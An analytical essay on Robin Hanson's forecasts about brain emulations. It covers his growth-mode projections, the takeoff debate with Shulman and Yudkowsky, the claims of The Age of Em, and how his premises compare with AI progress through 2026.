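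Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives 22 and 91 days, which doesn't match the article's range. The explanation is probably in Hanson's earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which fits curves to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC. In his preferred fit, industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, and the observed time is 15 years because the economy is still partway through the change from farming. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 9 and 38 days, which is close to the article's range. But this mixes two measures, because the factor of 60 was calculated from the 15-year figure. Using the fit's own ratios, Hanson gets 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

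The preferred fit combines an old mode of growth *x* with a new one *y* as

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

A large *a* makes the switch sudden, and an *a* near zero makes it gradual. Hanson estimates an *a* of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. For the switch to industry, he estimates that the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020. Growth that year should then be halfway between their two rates, at about 5.5 per cent, which would double output every 12 or 13 years. World output actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

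Hanson also tested his method by using data up to 1900 to forecast growth by 2000. His preferred fit predicted that output would grow 22-fold, and a simpler fit that adds up four exponential curves predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. But the simpler fit gives a far wider range for the next doubling time, from about 18 days to four years, and one of its curves, which doubles every 58 years, has no obvious historical meaning.

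### The record of the projection

Hanson's forecast date has varied a good deal. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post from June 1998, he suggested a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he looked at the supply and demand of investment capital and put the change roughly 150 years away. The machine intelligence paper then cited a median projection of around 2025 for a doubling time of one to two years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson expected the new growth mode within about 70 years. The 2008 article gives two estimates based on different counts of doublings: by one, the transition is already overdue, and by the other, it is due by around 2075.

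The 2025 projection has not come true. An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41 per cent a year, while world output grew by about 3.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2019, and American growth in 2026 shows no such jump. The miss confirms Hanson's own finding that the method is bad at predicting dates, but he had warned that the uncertainty was large, and one missed median doesn't refute the idea of growth eras.

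There are also only two past transitions between human eras. Hanson gets a third by counting the growth of animal brains, which isn't economic output. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* notes that Hanson, like most writers on the subject, doesn't systematically measure how well his curves fit. Hanson's own confidence varies. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he says that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In a blog post about the 2008 article, he says its printed opening was too bold. He had written in his draft that a discontinuity "may" come, but in the printed version he expects one.

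The same history can also be read as one smooth acceleration. In Roodman's model, the growth rate rises by about 46 per cent each time output doubles, and the median projection is for output to become infinite in 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally, but thinks it shows that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Models of this kind also have a poor record with dates. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot projected an infinite human population for Friday 13 November 2026.

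Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, attributes the end of the acceleration to falling birth rates. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. After about 1880, people had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke this feedback loop. Ems would restore it, because an em economy could use its output to build more minds directly. This mechanism seems a better reason to expect fast growth than the ratio between two earlier speed-ups, because it identifies a cause.

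Even steady exponential growth may be the wrong starting point. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity tends to rise by constant amounts, so its percentage growth slows. This fits poorly with a history made up of exponential eras. It matters less for the 1998 model, where general technology contributes only about 4 of the 45 percentage points of growth.

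### How sudden would the transition be?

We can't tell from either route who would get ems first, or how far ahead they would be. Hanson addressed this in his November 2008 post "Emulations Go Foom", which he and Yudkowsky reprinted. He expects dozens of groups to try once a project with a one per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, and most to fail within a decade. When one group produced a sane and cooperative em, investment would rise sharply, and he doubts that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

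The first ems might cost more to run than any human worker earns. Developers would simplify the emulation while checking that the em stayed sane, and Hanson expects this to make ems cheaper by several orders of magnitude before the easy savings ran out. Sales would start once an em cost much less than a human worker in some profession. Regulators and customers might then take months or years to accept ems. Meanwhile, technical knowledge would leak to rivals, as it did in farming and industry, so the leader would get very rich without taking over the world.

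Shulman replied the same day in Overcoming Bias' *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. Once an em is cheaper than a human engineer, the leading project can copy its own em engineers by the million and set them to improving ems. He describes this with three quantities: *s*, the researcher-years already spent on em design; *h*, the project's stock of hardware; and *e*, the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

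d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Shulman says steady doubling would require a very particular relationship between *e* and *s*. If *e* is proportional to *s*^*p*, for example, knowledge doubles steadily only when *p* is exactly 1. Progress slows down over time when *p* is lower and explodes when it is higher. He also says that ten times as much hardware would turn steady growth into an explosion, but in this example it would only make everything happen faster, without changing *p*. The extra speed could still be important by itself. A workforce a thousand times larger would do ten years of research in under four days, if research needed nothing except researchers' time. Experiments that take a fixed time would be a bottleneck here too.

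Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and Hanson's main opponent in the debate, doubted that anyone could make ems a thousand times more efficient without understanding how they worked. He argued that anyone who could make them that efficient without driving them mad could also make them smarter. If he was right, the advances that cut the cost of ems would also lead to minds smarter than ordinary human ones, and Hanson's picture of familiar people working in a faster economy would soon be out of date.

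Hanson replied to Shulman that a profitable product brings wealth but no special advantage in finding the next improvement, because anyone else with money can pay for research too. This argument holds if the leader sells its ems, since rivals could then hire the same engineers. A leader that kept all its ems for its own research would give up revenue that Hanson thinks few firms could resist. Shulman's scenario is therefore more plausible for a government, which could take over a country's server farms and wouldn't need the sales.

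## How The Age of Em built on the chapter, and whether emulations will come first

Hanson finds the transition to an em economy the hardest part to forecast, and he mostly leaves it out of *The Age of Em* (2016). The book starts after cheap ems have arrived and the economy has settled down. It applies standard theory, mainly economics, to a single technology, as Hanson had recommended in the 2009 chapter. Many of its conclusions also predate the book, as a comparison with Hanson's chapter summaries shows.

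| | Writings of 1994 to 2008 | *The Age of Em* |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Fall towards the cost of running an em | Within about a factor of four of that cost |
| Who gets copied | A few able and willing people | About 1,000 people, whose copies earn most wages |
| Growth | Economy doubles in a week to a month | Economy doubles every few weeks |
| Bodies and buildings | Tiny bodies, billions of ems in one tower | Much the same, in a few dense, hot cities |
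| Length of life | Some copies end early | Most ems are copies made for one short task |
| Social life | Ems copy themselves singly | Whole teams start and end together |
| Speed | Ems can run faster than humans | Speed affects rank, location and type of work |

Hanson gives the growth figure a new basis in a passage reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. He estimates that today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity and value to those they contain. If factories could make workers too, he reasons, the whole economy might copy itself about that fast. This is more concrete than extrapolating from past growth eras, but an economy also has to duplicate its power stations and buildings, which take longer to build than machine tools.

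The idea of giving emulations tiny bodies dates from Hanson's 1994 essay. Limbs have to keep up with the mind, and shorter limbs swing faster, so a mind running *k* times as fast as a human's suits a body 1/*k* as tall. Hanson's example ran about 260 times as fast as a human and stood about 7 millimetres tall.

### What speed does to firms and cities

By the time of his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson had worked out much more about the effects of em speed. He assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so employers would buy speed where it helps most, such as in management. If a firm has five levels and every boss has four subordinates, it employs 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 people. The 21 bosses on the top three levels spend much of their time in meetings with each other, and a single em running 21 times as fast could replace them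 all. Hanson infers that em firms could grow larger than human ones before coordination broke down.

Faster ems must also be closer together to meet virtually without noticing a delay. They notice one when a signal's round trip takes longer than their reaction time. Human reaction time is about a tenth of a second, in which light travels 30,000 km, or 15,000 km each way. An em running *k* times as fast can therefore meet comfortably with others up to about 15,000/*k* km away, which is about 60 km at 256 times human speed, 15 km at 1,000 times, and a metre at 16 million times. Fast ems would pay for central locations, and slower ones would be further out.

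By 2015, Hanson had added another argument for big cities. When a city's population doubles, output per person rises by about 10 per cent, but congestion costs per person rise by about 34 per cent. Ems who meet in virtual reality hardly need to travel, so they would keep the gain and avoid most of the congestion. He also noticed that typical communities had grown from bands of about 30 to villages of about 1,000 and cities of about a million, each roughly the square of the one before, which would make the next size a trillion. I put little weight on this squaring rule because it rests on three data points and, unlike the congestion argument, has no mechanism behind it.

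### Copies that last a day

In the book, "spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that an em makes at the start of a workday and that end or retire when it is over. An ordinary em who works 12 hours a day needs hardware for all 24, but a rested spur needs it only for the hours it works. Hanson estimates the saving at a factor of two or three. A spur's experience disappears with it, so spurs suit tasks that teach the worker little.

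In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor has the rest of the day off, so he remembers a life with two hours of work a day. But together the copies did 2,000 hours of plumbing, and the survivor's time off is less than 1 per cent of their total waking hours.

Ems who don't want to end could retire by running slowly. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, gives the example of an em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed. At a thousandth of that speed, it would cost ten cents a year, which the interest on $10 in savings would cover for ever at 1 per cent. But Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time before something stranger replaces it, and an em slowed a thousandfold would experience two years as about 17 hours.

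Copying also makes friendship awkward, since a friend's new copy won't remember last week's conversation. Hanson's solution is to copy teams of perhaps a hundred or a thousand ems together, with most of their friends and lovers inside the team. This seems an improvement on the 1994 essay, in which the lawyer's copy started life without her spouse. It also makes a labour market of copies look more stable, because workers who keep their friends have less reason to resent being copied.

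Humans remain on the margins, too slow to compete with ems, and live off investments that grow with the em economy. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom nobody kills for their savings, partly because killing them would threaten the institutions everyone else relies on. But retirees also vote, and they are the parents of the people who support them. Humans' safety in the em economy would depend much more on ems' reluctance to threaten the institutions they rely on themselves.

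### How far ahead can such a forecast reach?

Hanson defends his method with examples of successful forecasting, including battery cost trends, a 1967 book about the year 2000, and a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Scott Alexander objects on Slate Star Codex that all but Watkins's article looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and mostly predicted single numbers. Watkins did try to describe a whole society, but Alexander counts only 8 of his 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. Watkins expected, for example, strawberries the size of apples and an alphabet without C, X and Q.

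The most telling of these mistakes was Watkins's assumption that people would drop inefficient letters from the alphabet. Hanson similarly often predicts what ems will do by asking which institutions would be most efficient. Alexander suspects that Hanson does this partly to advertise reforms he already favours, such as prediction markets, in which people bet on future events so that prices reflect their combined judgement.

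In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's claims about what would happen if cheap ems came next. He doesn't address Watkins there. He comes closer to doing so in another Overcoming Bias post, *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, which distinguishes social weather from social climate. Nobody can forecast the weather months ahead, but someone who knows that carbon emissions are rising can forecast how the range of likely weather will shift. Hanson regards his detailed scenario as the middle of a wide distribution.

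The analogy works well for wages, because cheap copying pushes them down under many kinds of government, much as carbon warms the air regardless of the wind. It works less well for the book's two pages on em swearing or its auctions of city space, where other influences could easily outweigh the ones Hanson considers.

Farrell, a political scientist, had also objected in Washington Monthly that Hanson puts markets first and treats hierarchy as secondary. He contrasts the book with Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, in which the techniques for making emulated minds also reshape and break them, and vast hierarchies exploit the results. Farrell couldn't tell whether Hanson's ems were free or enslaved. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson again answers that the distinction mostly doesn't matter, but grants that some parts of the book depend on it, such as the discussion of how ems might discover they are enslaved.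 He also asks how Farrell can predict more hierarchy if nobody can predict such things.

That is a fair debating point, but Farrell's argument only requires that hierarchy be possible, and Hanson himself gives reasons to expect it. He writes in the book that central rulers become more feasible when a leader can run faster than everyone else and fill every trusted post with copies of himself.

Alexander also worries that employers will alter ems with the software equivalent of stimulants, or take control of their brains' reward centres, until they no longer resemble people. Hanson replies that rest, wandering thoughts and office friendships persist because they make people productive. A commenter under his post points out that an em altered to use 10 per cent less computing power could, with its copies, take over an industry, so even small improvements would be very profitable. Hanson's ems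 stay human because he assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to change them much. That assumption would quickly become harder to defend once researchers could experiment on copies.

### The case for emulations first

The book also depends on ems arriving before software that can do the same work. In 2008 Hanson thought copying the brain was the best chance of human-level machines within a century. He later added an estimate of how long ordinary AI would take, based on asking experienced AI researchers he met how far their own speciality had come in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, so Hanson expected AI to be less than halfway there when ems arrived.

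On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander disputes this estimate. Published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers gave a typical figure below 50 years, but Hanson set them aside in favour of his own conversations. For ems, Hanson relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and apparently asked no neuroscientists. To argue that more funding would not speed AI up much, he cited a study of public spending on crop research. Alexander also points out that engineers usually succeed without copying biology, as the Wright brothers did with an aeroplane that didn't flap its wings.

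In his reply, Hanson claimed less expertise on how likely ems were than on what they would do. When the writer Calum Chace called his view that ems would come first dogmatic, Hanson answered in the Overcoming Bias post *Chace on Age of Em* that it was no more dogmatic than expecting AI first. He was right that neither opinion is inherently more dogmatic, but even then one had better evidence than the other.

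### AI and emulation since 2016

AI has moved much faster than the researchers' answers implied, and too fast for a field with centuries still to go. Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of 35, from recent graduates to senior academics. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of that staff's work. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions.

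80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes models still struggling with complex, real-world work, including in trials where AI managers ran a real café and shop and had to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. This weakness matters for jobs, but it doesn't support an estimate of several centuries.

Hanson's survey probably went wrong because it treated progress in each speciality as separate. General methods have since advanced many of them together. For example, Alexander says specialised forecasting systems are only about six months ahead of general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. We would expect a longer lead if AI were a slow accumulation of separate tools.

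Emulation has made real progress, but from a much lower base. In 2016 researchers still could not convincingly simulate a nematode, a worm with about 300 neurons, and a $1.3 billion project to simulate part of a rat's brain was notorious as a failure. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, and about a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

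Scale may be an easier problem than modeling cells. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a working simulation and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Their simulation used one simple rule for every neuron, leaving out most of the differences between cell types. That is enough to trace a reflex, but an em has to keep a particular person's memories and skills. Hanson guessed in 2008 that cell models would be the slowest part of the project, and so far that looks right.

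Capable AI may well shorten the work of developing brain emulations. Ems would then arrive because AI had come first, in an economy where software already did many of the jobs Hanson expected ems to do.

### Hanson's later view

Hanson responds to this in a later post on Overcoming Bias, arguing that ems could take jobs back from software. Software has an advantage over human workers partly because it runs on hardware that keeps improving, while brains do not. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so that advantage would disappear. Each kind of program would then be better at some tasks. Hanson thinks ems would be better at many of them, because brains integrate their knowledge unusually well, whereas engineers build artificial software from separate modules that are quicker to write but go out of date sooner.

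He also compares technologies that replace older ones almost completely, as asphalt replaced gravel on busy roads, with technologies that leave the older ones in wide use. Replacement tends to be nearly complete when the new technology is a single thing with a large advantage everywhere. Mental work and software are both very varied, so he expects the takeover to be gradual unless one team discovers a key to general intelligence, a scenario he calls "pretty crazy". Events have partly supported this view, since several firms sell models of similar ability and no single team has pulled far ahead. But those models are far more general than the collection of tools he had in mind.

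The post also quotes the book as giving at least a 5 per cent unconditional chance that its analysis would usefully inform the future (Slate Star Codex quotes the figure as 10 per cent), and Hanson raises this to 80 per cent. The claim he offers to bet on applies only once ems are as cheap as the median human worker, and he leaves blank how soon afterwards they must succeed and what share of world income they must earn. So the 80 per cent can't be read as the probability that anyone will make ems, let alone that they will come before human-level AI.

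Hanson has kept presenting the scenario. In the workshop talk *What if Cheap Emulations?*, Hanson (2023) suggested that the em era could begin within the next century and that the transition would take less than a decade. In 2026 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, recorded him giving a talk in Puerto Rico under the book's original title.

But Hanson had also seen early on that ordinary software deserved the same kind of analysis. In 2015 he proposed a three-year study of a world in which human-level AI comes from a steady accumulation of software and no single actor controls it. The version in George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* is a request to Open Philanthropy for $264,525. Hanson planned to collect models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, and then apply them to AI. In the proposal, he says that half an emulation is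 worth very little, so the change to ems would be abrupt, while AI below the human level is already valuable, so people would have time to watch the change happen. This gradual path describes the mid-2020s better than anything in *The Age of Em*.

Because Hanson expects gradual change, he would save most of the effort to control AI until there are concrete systems to learn from. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he compares controlling AI to controlling an organisation, and says that people in 1500 could have done little to prepare for the organisations of the twentieth century. Many concrete AI systems exist as of late 2026, so by his own argument the work on controlling them should no longer wait.

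### Which premises fit today's AI?

Hanson's analysis of copying applies almost unchanged to trained AI models. A firm can run as many copies of a model as its hardware allows, and it spreads the cost of training over all of them, as in Hanson's wage rule. Developers also have the same worry that competition may push prices too low to recover that cost.

The human wants that shape Hanson's em economy do not carry over to language models. In a 2017 talk, Hanson notes that someone would have to convince a new em that it was the emulation, since its last memory would be of being the human. It would still want money, rest and company, and much of the book follows from those wants, including the loans, the teams and the slow retirements. Developers train a language model to do what its users ask, and it works without being offered a wage, so wages can fall without the selection of willing workers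 that Hanson described in 1994.

Ems and AI also differ in their range of skills. An em could do everything its original did. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. In Furman's estimate, AI replaces most of the work of 25 people and makes the other ten more productive, so it substitutes for some economists and complements others. Ems copied from the ten would replace them as well.

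Hanson expects wages to take a larger share of world income in the em economy, because ems are workers and do nearly everything. When a customer pays for an AI's work, the money goes to the company that runs the model and its suppliers, not to the AI, and economists count much of it as income from capital. The same fall in the price of labour could therefore raise labour's share of income in an em economy and lower it in an AI economy. An em that earned slightly more than its running costs could also save and buy its own hardware, whereas the surplus from an AI's work goes to owners, or to customers through lower prices.

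An em economy would also need very few beginners, because it could train one economist and copy her. But an office of ten experienced people and an AI still has to replace those ten when they leave, and Furman is concerned about the people who used to learn by doing work that AI can now do.
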